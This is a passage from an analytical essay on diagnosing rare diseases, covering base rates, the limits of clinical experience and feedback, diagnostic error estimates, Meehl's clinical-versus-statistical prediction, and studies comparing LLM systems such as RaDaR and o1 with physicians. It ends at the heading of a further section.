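The authorities also disagree about which diseases are rare. Only about 35% of the diseases in Mondo's rare subset are classed as rare by all of them. Rarity can also depend on location. Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, affects about one young child in 324 in Japan but at most one in 6,500 in Europe.

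### What one doctor can expect to see

Suppose that a family doctor looks after 2,000 patients for 30 years, and that a disease strikes one person in 100,000 each year. The number of new cases to expect is:

2,000 patients × 30 years × 1/100,000 per year = 0.6

If cases occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With 0.6 cases expected, the chance of seeing none is e^−0.6, or 55%.

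| New cases per year | Expected in 30 years | Chance of never seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 people | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 people | 0.6 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 people | 0.06 | 94% |

So a doctor cannot rely on having met a given rare disease before, but will have many patients with some rare disease. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) added up the prevalence (the share of people who have a disease at a given time) of 3,585 diseases from Orphanet's database. For many diseases Orphanet gives only a range, such as one to nine people in 100,000, so the researchers calculated a low and a high total. They estimated that between 3.5% and 5.9% of people have a rare disease, or 70 to 118 of the doctor's 2,000 patients.

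European policy documents had long put the share of people with a rare disease at 6% to 8%. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues traced this figure to American reports that gave no analysis to support it. Their own estimate leaves out rare infections and rare cancers. According to a registry study they cite, about 4.3 million people in the European Union were living with a diagnosis of rare cancer. Counting them would add roughly 17 patients to the practice.

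These patients are concentrated in a small number of diseases. Of the diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million, while 390 account for more than 98% of the patients. In a practice of 2,000 people, at most one or two would have any of the remaining 3,195 diseases. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* reports nearly the same concentration, with 404 diseases accounting for 98% of patients, but it uses the same database, so it is not an independent check.

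This concentration of patients in relatively few diseases considerably weakens the argument from memory. A doctor who could recognise 390 diseases would be prepared for nearly all the rare-disease patients in the practice, and many of those patients will already have a diagnosis from childhood, when most rare diseases begin.

The estimate for the rarest diseases is uncertain. For 2,840 of them, Nguengang Wakap and colleagues could only add up published cases and families, which leaves out patients who were never diagnosed or written about. They counted 89,098 patients worldwide. Even if there were a hundred patients for each published one, these diseases would account for only 2% to 3% of people with a rare disease.

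### How long patients wait for a diagnosis

Patients with a rare disease wait 6.2 years on average for a confirmed diagnosis, according to earlier studies cited in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Nearly half make more than five visits, and on average they see six to eight clinicians.

Chen and colleagues also measured the delay in the records of 113 patients at two large hospitals in Beijing. On average, 46 months passed from the first symptoms until a doctor wrote down a suspicion of the right disease. About 40 of those months passed before the patient reached either hospital, though nearly all the patients had already seen doctors elsewhere. The standard deviation was 70 months, larger than the average, so a few very long waits probably account for much of the total.

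A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a late one. Fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva gradually turns muscle into bone and affects about one person in two million. According to Mondo's page on rare diseases, 87% of these patients first received a wrong diagnosis and 67% had an unnecessary biopsy. Cutting into a swelling can trigger new bone growth in these patients.

Gaps in doctors' knowledge explain only part of the delay. Some diseases take years to develop their characteristic signs, and patients also wait for appointments and tests. One of the 113 patients had lived for 16 years with fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body. Genetic tests on blood had missed the mutation, which was present only in the affected tissue. Doctors had to suspect the disease before they would think to test that tissue.

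### Why doctors start with common diseases

Most visits to a family doctor are for a fairly short list of problems, such as colds, high blood pressure, back pain, diabetes and anxiety. A doctor or machine that often suspected rare diseases would nearly always be wrong.

When a disease is rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, even if it has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, considerably better than the system for diabetic eye disease described earlier. If one patient in 10,000 has the disease, the detector will flag about 100 healthy people and an average of 0.95 sick ones per 10,000 patients, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are right. Testing for more diseases increases the chance that a healthy patient gets a false alarm. If a system had one such detector for each of the 390 less rare diseases, and the detectors made their errors independently, 98% of healthy patients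 would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^390).

This is a good reason not to run the detector on everybody, but it applies much less to patients with an unusual combination of findings. If one in 100 patients with that combination has the disease, 49% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

Family doctors work in a way that raises the base rate of rare disease before anyone looks for one. With a new headache, for example, the doctor first checks for the few causes that could kill or blind the patient within days, such as a bleed around the brain, meningitis or, in an older person, inflamed arteries at the temple. Most headaches go away, so if there is no sign of these causes, the doctor treats the pain and asks the patient to come back if it has not gone in a few weeks.

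Suppose that one in 1,000 patients with some vague complaint has a rare disease, and that 90% of the others recover within six weeks. Among the patients who return, about one in 100 has the rare disease. The doctor can refer patients whose symptoms remain unexplained to a specialist. An even larger share of the specialist's patients will have rare diseases, which justifies more expensive tests.

With this method, the patient with the rare disease has to wait along with everyone else, and somebody has to notice that the patient has not recovered. A patient who sees six to eight clinicians in turn may have to start again with the common diseases each time. A machine could help by keeping track of the whole history, or by suggesting rare diseases only when a doctor asks about a patient who is still ill.

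### From lists of findings to whole records

Software for diagnosing rare diseases is older than LLMs. Many programs rely on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for patients' findings. A clinician or another program first translates the patient's record into this vocabulary, and the software then ranks diseases by how well their known findings match the patient's. One of these programs, LIRICAL, calculates how strongly each finding supports or counts against each disease. Another, Exomiser, can combine the findings with the patient's DNA sequence.

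Translating a record in this way loses detail. Hamosh similarly complains that some research papers record only that seizures were present, without describing their type, severity or treatment.

DeepRare, a system published by Zhao and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, divides diagnosis among several LLM-based components. It takes the patient's findings, standard vocabulary terms and any genetic data, and produces a ranked list of diseases with the evidence for each.

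Chen and colleagues instead built RaDaR, a single LLM that reads the record as the doctors wrote it. It is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so patients' data need not be sent elsewhere. They trained it on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 invented cases. To invent a case, a program drew findings from Orphanet's description of a disease, made some of them vaguer, left others out and added a few misleading ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a case history from these findings without being given the disease's name, then was given the name and corrected anything implausible.

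When Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model on the invented cases alone, it did about as well as one trained only on real reports (39.1% against 37.6%). Inventing cases is an easy way to train a model on diseases with few published patients, but the cases can only rearrange what somebody has already recorded, so they don't give the machine experience that doctors lack. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from RaDaR's training data because no database describes their findings well enough to invent cases from.

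Chen and colleagues scored RaDaR by how often its five suggestions included the right disease. The score was 42.5% on published cases that stopped before the decisive tests and 70.3% on cases that ran up to the final diagnosis. It ranged from 48.1% to 84.1% on records from four hospitals. RaDaR did better overall than the open models in the comparison, which date from 2024 and 2025, but Chen and colleagues did not test it against any commercial LLM.

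Chen and colleagues ran DeepRare on records from three of the hospitals, where RaDaR led by 21 to 35 percentage points. The comparison was somewhat unfair to DeepRare, because one of its tools was offline and part of its case library was unavailable. RaDaR also had the full text, whereas DeepRare worked from extracted findings. When RaDaR was restricted to findings as well, its score fell by about half at the largest of the three hospitals.

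| Hospital | RaDaR, full text | RaDaR, findings only | DeepRare (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union (211 cases) | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu (35 cases) | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing (27 cases) | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

When given only the findings, RaDaR did worse than DeepRare at two of the three hospitals, though this comparison used very few cases. RaDaR's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from reading the whole record.

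Chen and colleagues tested whether RaDaR could shorten the wait by giving it the 113 Beijing patients' records as they stood at each visit and asking for up to ten possible diseases. In 61% of cases, RaDaR listed the right disease before the doctors had written it down. In 26% it did so at the same visit, and in 13% it never did. The average lead was 1.9 months. For the patient with fatty overgrowth, RaDaR suggested the disease at the first visit, whereas the doctors considered it at the fourth.

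A lead of 1.9 months is small compared with a delay of 46 months, but most of the delay came before these patients reached the hospital. RaDaR might save more time if a family doctor used it earlier, though the early records would contain less information. The comparison also favors RaDaR, because it could list ten diseases at every visit without anyone having to test for them, and a doctor may suspect a disease before writing it down.

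### A randomised trial with 84 doctors

Chen and colleagues also tested whether doctors diagnose better with RaDaR. In January 2026 they used social media to recruit 84 doctors in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology from 28 hospitals. Those who finished the study had a median of four years' experience.

Each doctor received five cases from their own specialty, drawn from 50 real patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Each case description stopped before the diagnosis or any decisive test. The doctors first gave a diagnosis from their own knowledge and then tried again with help. One group could search the internet but not use any LLM, and the other could use both the internet and RaDaR. The researchers paired doctors by specialty and experience, randomly assigned one doctor from each pair to each group, and gave both doctors the same cases. The reviewers who scored the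 answers did not know which group a doctor was in.

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points over internet search (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7) and took no more time. Doctors who used it solved an average of about two and a half cases out of five, compared with fewer than one and a half for those who searched the internet. The improvement did not differ significantly between specialties or between newer and more experienced doctors.

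But the doctors with RaDaR were also more confident in their wrong answers. They were confidently wrong in about 33% of all their cases, compared with 20% for doctors using internet search alone (the share of wrong answers multiplied by the share of those given with high confidence). Chen and colleagues treat their analysis of confidence as exploratory. If the result holds up, it matters for referral, because a doctor who feels certain of a wrong diagnosis may start treatment instead of sending the patient on.

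The control group could not use general-purpose LLMs, which many doctors now consult, so the trial did not test whether a specialised model is better than an ordinary chatbot. Reviewers accepted "closely related" diagnoses as correct, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the right disease had to be a doctor's final answer or just one on a list. The analysis excluded eight doctors who dropped out, apparently six of them from the RaDaR group. Even if those six had got every case wrong, the group would still have averaged 42%.

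A more serious limitation is that every patient in the trial had a rare disease. The doctors had good reason to expect this, because the enrolment questionnaire had asked them about using LLMs to diagnose rare diseases. In a clinic, they would not know which patients to use RaDaR for. Suppose a doctor uses it for 100 patients with unexplained symptoms, ten of whom have a rare disease, and it lists five diseases each time. At the 42.5% rate from the published cases without decisive tests, about four of its 500 suggestions would be right. The trial did not test how well doctors would reject the rest.

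## What clinical experience teaches and where it stops

A doctor who gets five possible diagnoses from a machine has to reject the wrong ones, and most people expect an experienced doctor to do this better than a new one. Family doctors may never see a given rare disease, but they see common ones hundreds of times. How much they learn from these cases depends on what they later find out about them.

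### How doctors recognise a disease

An experienced doctor can recognise shingles in seconds from a band of blisters on one side of the chest. The psychologist Herbert Simon explained this kind of intuition as ordinary recognition. Something in the situation calls up information stored in memory, such as an illness script, and that information supplies the answer.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out what they could agree on about expert intuition. Kahneman had studied how intuitive judgements go wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers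 asked them about particular babies and drew up a list of signs. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, and some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, so a machine trained on everything then in print would not have learned them.

Recognition usually brings one diagnosis to mind. Checking it is slower and takes effort, because the doctor has to look for findings it does not explain and think of other diseases that might explain them. A rash that looks like shingles but covers both sides of the body should make the doctor reconsider, since shingles rarely crosses the midline. Klein considers noticing such a mismatch a sign of expertise.

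A wrong intuition feels much like a right one. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together, even if each piece is weak. A doctor can therefore feel very sure of a coherent explanation that rests on poor evidence.

### Why diagnosis gives poor feedback

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for reliable intuition. The signs a person can observe must have stable links to what happens next, and the person must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Picking individual stocks fails the first, because a stock's current price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Kahneman and Klein think medicine meets the first condition fairly well.

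Clinicians often don't find out whether their diagnoses were right. Suppose an emergency doctor sends 100 patients with chest pain home with a diagnosis of indigestion, and five of them have heart disease. If four of the five later go to a different hospital, the doctor hears of one mistake and may believe that 99% of the diagnoses were right, when only 95% were. Patients who recover without help from the treatment can also mislead doctors. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for viral bronchitis will see nearly everyone get better and may credit the drug. *Framing diagnostic error* points out that agreement among several clinicians can also hide a mistake, which may come to light only in retrospect or after a complaint.

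Misleading feedback is sometimes worse than no feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he infected the people he had picked out and his predictions came true.

Feedback also differs between jobs within medicine. An anaesthetist who gives too large a dose sees the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes, but a radiologist who clears a mammogram may never learn that the woman had cancer. In a 1992 review of expertise, James Shanteau listed physicians among both the professions with genuine skill and those without, because they did well at some tasks and badly at others. Kahneman and Klein believe that most professions are like this, and that professionals find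 it hard to tell where their own skill ends.

Automated systems have the same problem. If the record of a patient with heart disease says "indigestion" and nobody corrects it, a system trained on that record will learn the mistake, and adding more records with the same kind of error will not fix it. Linking records between hospitals would give developers better training data. It would also let a hospital send its doctors a monthly list of what happened to the patients they sent home, which might improve their diagnoses even without AI.

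### Years in practice and quality of care

Doctors with more years in practice do not reliably give better care. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, searched for studies published between 1966 and June 2004 that related a doctor's age or years in practice to knowledge or quality of care. They found 59 articles containing 62 evaluations. In 32 of these (52%), performance fell with experience on every outcome measured, and in another 13 it fell on some outcomes and did not change on the rest. Only one evaluation found that more experienced doctors did better on every outcome.

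| What the studies measured | Evaluations | Worse with experience on some or all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' health outcomes | 7 | 4 |

The largest effects are in knowledge, as one would expect if doctors learn most of their medicine in training and update it irregularly. In one survey about treating heart attacks, doctors under 40 were more likely than older doctors to believe in the drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in a drug that trials had discredited. Not every study found a steady decline. A 1976 study of 454 physicians found the most appropriate care among those who had practised for 6 to 15 years.

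These studies compared older and younger doctors at one point in time, so they cannot show that any individual doctor got worse. The older doctors had trained before evidence-based medicine became common, and today's young doctors may age better. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge this cohort effect and would have preferred to follow the same doctors throughout their careers, but they considered that impractical. Even in such a study, medicine would have changed during the doctors' careers.

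Many of the studies also measured quality by whether doctors followed guidelines. This favours doctors who learned the guidelines recently, and counts justified departures from them as failures. It is also a weak test of diagnosis. The 24 evaluations in the second row mostly concern practices such as offering cancer screening, which a doctor can do perfectly while missing the cause of a patient's breathlessness. One exception was a survey that gave written cases to 278 psychiatrists and found that the odds of correctly diagnosing depression fell by about 40% for each additional ten years of age or practice. Choudhry and colleagues concede that older doctors may be better diagnosticians or have better judgement in complex cases, and that nobody had rigorously tested this.

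Robert Fletcher, one of the three researchers, told American Medical News (2005) that doctors must be able to look up answers at the time of care. He did not think more diligent reading would solve the problem. He also advised doctors to check conditions they think they know well, because medical knowledge may have changed. This advice is hard to follow, since a doctor has little reason to look up something that feels familiar.

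Deaths are a better measure than guideline adherence, provided that older and younger doctors treat similar patients. To make the patients comparable, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, studied hospitalists, who treat only hospital inpatients and usually work in scheduled shifts. Which hospitalist a patient gets depends largely on who is working that day, so the assignment is close to random. The study covered 736,537 admissions of Medicare patients aged 65 or over, treated by 18,854 hospitalists between 2011 and 2014. It compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for factors including the patients' illnesses, age and income.

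Among patients whose doctor was under 40, 10.8% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 11.1% for doctors in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those aged 60 or over. The difference between the youngest and oldest groups was about one extra death for every 77 patients, and it depended heavily on how many patients the doctor treated.

| Doctor's estimated admissions per year | Change in odds of death per ten years of doctor's age | 95% confidence interval |
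|---|---|---|
| Low (up to about 90) | +19% | +14% to +23% |
| Medium (about 91 to 200) | +6% | +3% to +9% |
| High (more than about 200) | +1% | −1% to +3% |

Patients whose doctors treated many people also had the lowest mortality overall. In Harvard Medical School's *Study links physician age patient mortality risk*, Tsugawa calls a physician's age "inconsequential" as long as they treat many patients. Regular practice may well preserve skill, but nobody assigned the doctors their patient volumes, and some older doctors may have cut their hours because they were ill or already struggling. The study also cannot separate diagnosis from treatment. Older doctors' patients were more likely to die of sepsis, heart failure and chronic lung disease, but not of pneumonia, and a doctor can diagnose any of these correctly and still treat it badly.

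Later reviews are less clear. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) examined 52 studies published since Choudhry's search and found no clear link between experience and overall quality, though more experienced doctors gave safer care, particularly in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, found 17 studies covering over seven million patients, but only three concerned medical care rather than surgery. Those three gave some evidence of lower mortality among patients of younger physicians, whereas in surgery mortality was generally lower among patients of older surgeons. This contrast fits the theory about feedback, since a surgeon sees a bleeding vessel at once. But the contrast is uncertain, because a 2022 meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*,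 found 14% higher mortality among patients of old surgeons than among those of middle-aged ones.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that doctors do not simply get better every year. It does not show how good they are at diagnosis. To measure that, researchers have to count diagnostic mistakes.

### How often diagnosis fails

By the usual estimate, about 5% of American adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in clinics each year. Hardeep Singh and two colleagues published this figure in 2014 by combining three of their earlier studies. In the main study, a computer searched the records of two health systems for patients who had made an unplanned return visit or been hospitalized within two weeks of seeing a primary care doctor. Physicians then read the charts to judge whether the first doctor had missed something. The other two studies covered delayed diagnoses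 of colorectal and lung cancer. Only about 0.15% of American adults develop one of these cancers each year, so nearly all of the 5% comes from the main study's two health systems.

Singh's team counted an error when a doctor had missed an opportunity to make the right diagnosis in time from the evidence available. This definition, which *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* also adopts for English general practice, avoids blaming a doctor for missing a disease that had not yet shown signs. But the reviewers knew that the patient had come back, and a warning sign is much easier to see in hindsight. On the other hand, they could not find errors in patients who later went elsewhere for care.

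Singh's team estimated that about half of these errors could cause harm. A 2025 study of Medicare patients, *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, reports this estimate as nearly half "causing serious harm", which is a much stronger claim.

David Newman-Toker of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues estimated serious harm directly in 2023. They put it at 795,000 Americans a year, of whom 371,000 die and 424,000 are left permanently disabled. The researchers first used hospital data and cancer registries to count new cases of three kinds of dangerous disease: 6.0 million vascular events such as strokes, 6.2 million infections and 1.5 million cancers. They then took rates of misdiagnosis and harm from published studies of 15 of these diseases. On average, doctors misdiagnosed 11.1% of cases, and 4.4% of patients suffered serious harm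 as a result:

13.7 million cases × 4.4% ≈ 603,000 people seriously harmed

Scaling this up to all other diseases gave 795,000, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. More conservative assumptions gave 549,000.

Only about half of the total comes from the 15 diseases for which the team had published error rates to work from, and the rest is extrapolation. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites miss rates ranging from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses. Estimating how many deaths misdiagnosis caused is even harder, because some of these patients would have died even with the right diagnosis. The estimate implies that diagnostic error contributes to about one in seven American deaths, whereas an older estimate cited in *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan*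 was 40,000 to 80,000 deaths a year.

The harshest criticism concerned a related report that Newman-Toker led for a US government agency in 2022, which estimated that emergency departments misdiagnose more than 7 million patients a year. Ten organisations of emergency physicians objected to its sources and interpretation of the data, according to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*. The 2025 Medicare study also notes that the report's overall estimates come from four small studies, none of them American. Neither criticism directly refutes the figure of 795,000, but that figure also depends on applying rates from small groups of patients to a whole country.

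Even by the low estimates, the problem is serious, and Blease is right that doctors' mistakes are a fair standard for judging machines. The causes of these mistakes determine whether they support the argument from reading.

### How many errors come from missing knowledge

Doctors may miss a disease because they never learned about it. More often, they know the disease but do not think of it, or they think of it and wrongly dismiss it. They may also suspect the right disease and order the right test, but no one reads the result.

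Mark Graber and two colleagues tried to separate these causes in 2005 by examining 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, mostly at teaching hospitals. Problems with the organisation, such as lost results or poor communication, played a part in 65 cases. Errors in the doctor's thinking played a part in 74, and many cases involved both. Graber's team identified 320 separate thinking errors:

| Type of thinking error | Share of the 320 |
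|---|---|
| Faulty synthesis (misjudging or failing to combine the information) | 83% |
| Faulty data gathering (such as an incomplete examination) | 14% |
| Faulty or missing knowledge | 3% |

The last row amounts to 11 errors, so missing knowledge contributed to at most 11 of the 100 cases. The most common thinking error was premature closure, in which the doctor stops considering other diseases after finding one that seems to fit.

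Singh and his colleagues found something similar in primary care. In their 2013 analysis of 190 confirmed errors, the diseases that doctors missed most often included pneumonia, heart failure, kidney failure, cancer and urinary infections, all of which every family doctor knows. In 79% of cases something went wrong during the visit itself, usually in taking the history, examining the patient or ordering tests.

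Both studies probably understate the importance of knowledge. A reviewer can see from a chart that the doctor stopped at the first plausible diagnosis, but usually not whether the doctor had ever heard of the right one. If the reviewers had not heard of it either, they would not have recorded an error. Rare diseases, for which the argument from reading is strongest, are therefore likely to be missing from such samples.

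For common diseases, the argument explains few of the errors. A machine could still help by listing alternatives, which might prompt a doctor who had settled on one diagnosis too soon to reconsider. That benefit has little to do with how many papers the machine has read. A list would not help much when the patient's history is incomplete, because the machine would be working from the same history. When nobody has read a test result, a simple program to remind the doctor would do more good than a better diagnosis.

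### Clinical judgement compared with a formula

Long before LLMs, psychologists had evidence that people combine information badly. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the clinicians' information, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians forgot about base rates when they discussed an individual case.

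Unlike a person, a formula also gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts. In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no knowledge the clinicians lacked, so their advantage must have come from consistency.

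*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas clearly did better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap. Giving clinicians more data did not generally close it either, although they had more data than the formula in most of the 8 studies where they did better. The formulas' advantage was larger when the information included an interview with the patient.

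The result is among the most robust in psychology, but it is easy to apply too widely. In nearly half of the studies, clinicians did as well as the formula. Kahneman and Klein point out that formulas did better mainly where the signs were weak and the outcome was hard to predict. The studies did not find clinicians overlooking strong, obvious signs. A formula also needs a measurable outcome and many similar past cases, which developers rarely have for an unusual disease.

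Unlike Goldberg's formulas, an LLM can give different answers to the same case on different occasions, or when someone rewords the description, so it does not automatically have the consistency that made the formulas better than his clinicians.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which people should overrule the formula. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation does not include broken legs, because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it, but anyone sensible would now predict that the professor will stay at home.

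A clinician may know a fact that overrides a program's prediction. A program might estimate a 90% chance of appendicitis from a patient's pain, fever and blood count. If the surgeon knows that another hospital removed the patient's appendix ten years ago, the surgeon should ignore that estimate.

Meehl did not think this justified overruling formulas often. A broken leg is a plain fact that nearly settles the question, whereas clinicians tend to make exceptions for vaguer reasons, such as a feeling that this patient is different. In a 1989 article in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

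This happens because real exceptions are rare. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question. It is wrong for the one patient in 100 who has a "broken leg" and right for 90% of the others. A doctor spots nine out of ten of the real exceptions but also sees some that aren't there. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients if the doctor wrongly makes an exception for 5% or 1% of the ordinary cases.

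| Per 1,000 patients | 5% false exceptions | 1% false exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Real exceptions corrected | 9 | 9 |
| Formula's other errors corrected by luck | 5 | 1 |
| Right answers made wrong | 45 | 9 |
| Net change in right answers | −31 | +1 |

Even when a doctor is wrong about only one ordinary patient in 100, overruling the formula causes about as many errors as it prevents. The doctor does much better by overruling it only for a fact that the formula did not take into account, and that is certain and nearly settles the diagnosis. Trials in which clinicians overrule AI systems can test whether clinicians do so only for such facts.

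An LLM makes the third condition harder to meet, because anyone can type "appendix removed ten years ago" into it, and it may then drop appendicitis from its list. A formula with three inputs cannot accept that information. But someone still has to ask the patient about earlier operations or notice the scar, and realise that the operation is worth mentioning to the LLM.

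## Tests of AI systems against physicians

Two studies that *Science* published in 2026 each reported that an AI system diagnosed more accurately than the physicians it was tested against. In the April study, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave a model the notes that nurses and doctors had already written. In the October study, Microsoft gave its system only two or three sentences about each patient, and the system had to request everything else.

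### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 models, which date from late 2024 and reason at length before answering. Most of the experiments used written cases, but one used the records of real patients from Beth Israel's emergency department. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the researchers drew 80 patients at random from a two-week period, all of whom the hospital had admitted to a general medical service or to intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them.

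The researchers used each patient's record as it stood at three points: at triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; after the emergency doctor's assessment; and on admission. At each point, two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors), o1 and the older GPT-4o each read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Both physicians were internists, and neither met the patients.

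Two other attending physicians, both members of the research team, read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on a reference diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 (nothing close to the reference diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis). Scores of 4 or 5 counted as correct. Software had spelled out the abbreviations and put all the lists into one format to hide who had written them. This worked well, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

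| Point in care | What the record contained | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, complaint, vital signs, nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor | History, examination, test results, the doctor's reasoning | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | Admitting doctor's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

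At triage, o1 was right or very nearly right about 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients, 62 to 60. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages. The graders' judgement also matters at this sample size, and they gave the same score to only 54% of the lists of diagnoses before discussing their differences.

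The gap may have narrowed because, by the last stage, o1 and the two physicians were partly reading other doctors' conclusions. An emergency doctor's note includes what that doctor thinks is wrong, and an admission note includes an assessment and a plan. The comparison is still fair because everyone had the same text, but o1 would probably not have reached 82% without those doctors' work. Its triage result is more impressive, though a nurse had already written down a presumptive diagnosis at that stage.

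Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper by Brodeur and colleagues but thought its press release was too optimistic. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he objected to the claim that the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", since its task was to write a list for a second opinion. Brodeur and colleagues make much the same point in the paper. Emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient, and they can often do this before they know the diagnosis.

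### Published cases and management plans

The same team gave o1-preview, an early release of the model, several sets of written cases. The largest set contained 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the series that the makers of INTERNIST-1 used in 1982. In these conferences, an expert reasons aloud about a difficult case before a colleague reveals the diagnosis.

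The model's score on the conferences depends heavily on what counts as correct. It listed the right diagnosis first in 52% of cases and included it in its list in 78.3%. If a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis also counts, the figure is 97.9%. For 136 of the cases, the graders compared the tests it proposed with those the patient's doctors had ordered, and judged its choice correct in 87.5%.

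The other written tasks were smaller:

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis (perfect scores) | 20, in four stages each | 78 of 80 | Attending physicians 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 |
| Planning a patient's care (median score) | 5 | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnosing cases that nobody has published (median score) | 6 | 97% | 74% |

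The figures for planning care have attracted the most criticism. The physicians' scores come from an earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 doctors answered the same questions between November 2023 and April 2024. A physician who writes as allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that the marking scheme awarded points for each item a respondent mentioned and deducted none for wrong or unnecessary tests. Such a scheme favors a model that lists everything over a busy doctor who writes down only the next two steps. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4, which tends to write long answers, scored only 42% on the same cases.

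The researchers who adapted the six cases have kept them unpublished so that models cannot be trained on them. After adjustment, o1-preview scored 20.2 percentage points higher on these cases than physicians using conventional resources. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 40.9, so the difference just misses statistical significance, and six cases are too few to settle whether the model does better than physicians.

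Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that could kill or seriously harm a patient, appeared on the lists for 18 triage cases. The model included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than attending physicians, trainees or GPT-4 did. The abstract nevertheless claims that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. The 2024 version also called the model's performance superhuman, a word that does not appear in the published title or abstract.

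In a final set of five primary care cases, the task was to estimate probabilities instead of naming a diagnosis, for example how likely a disease was before and after a positive test. The estimates of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants varied widely. The model's estimates varied much less, and its figure for heart disease after a test was considerably closer to the reference figure than the clinicians' were. Meehl and Goldberg found this kind of consistency in their formulas, and the result suggests that an LLM may have some of it when the question is narrow enough.

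### A test in which the machine has to ask

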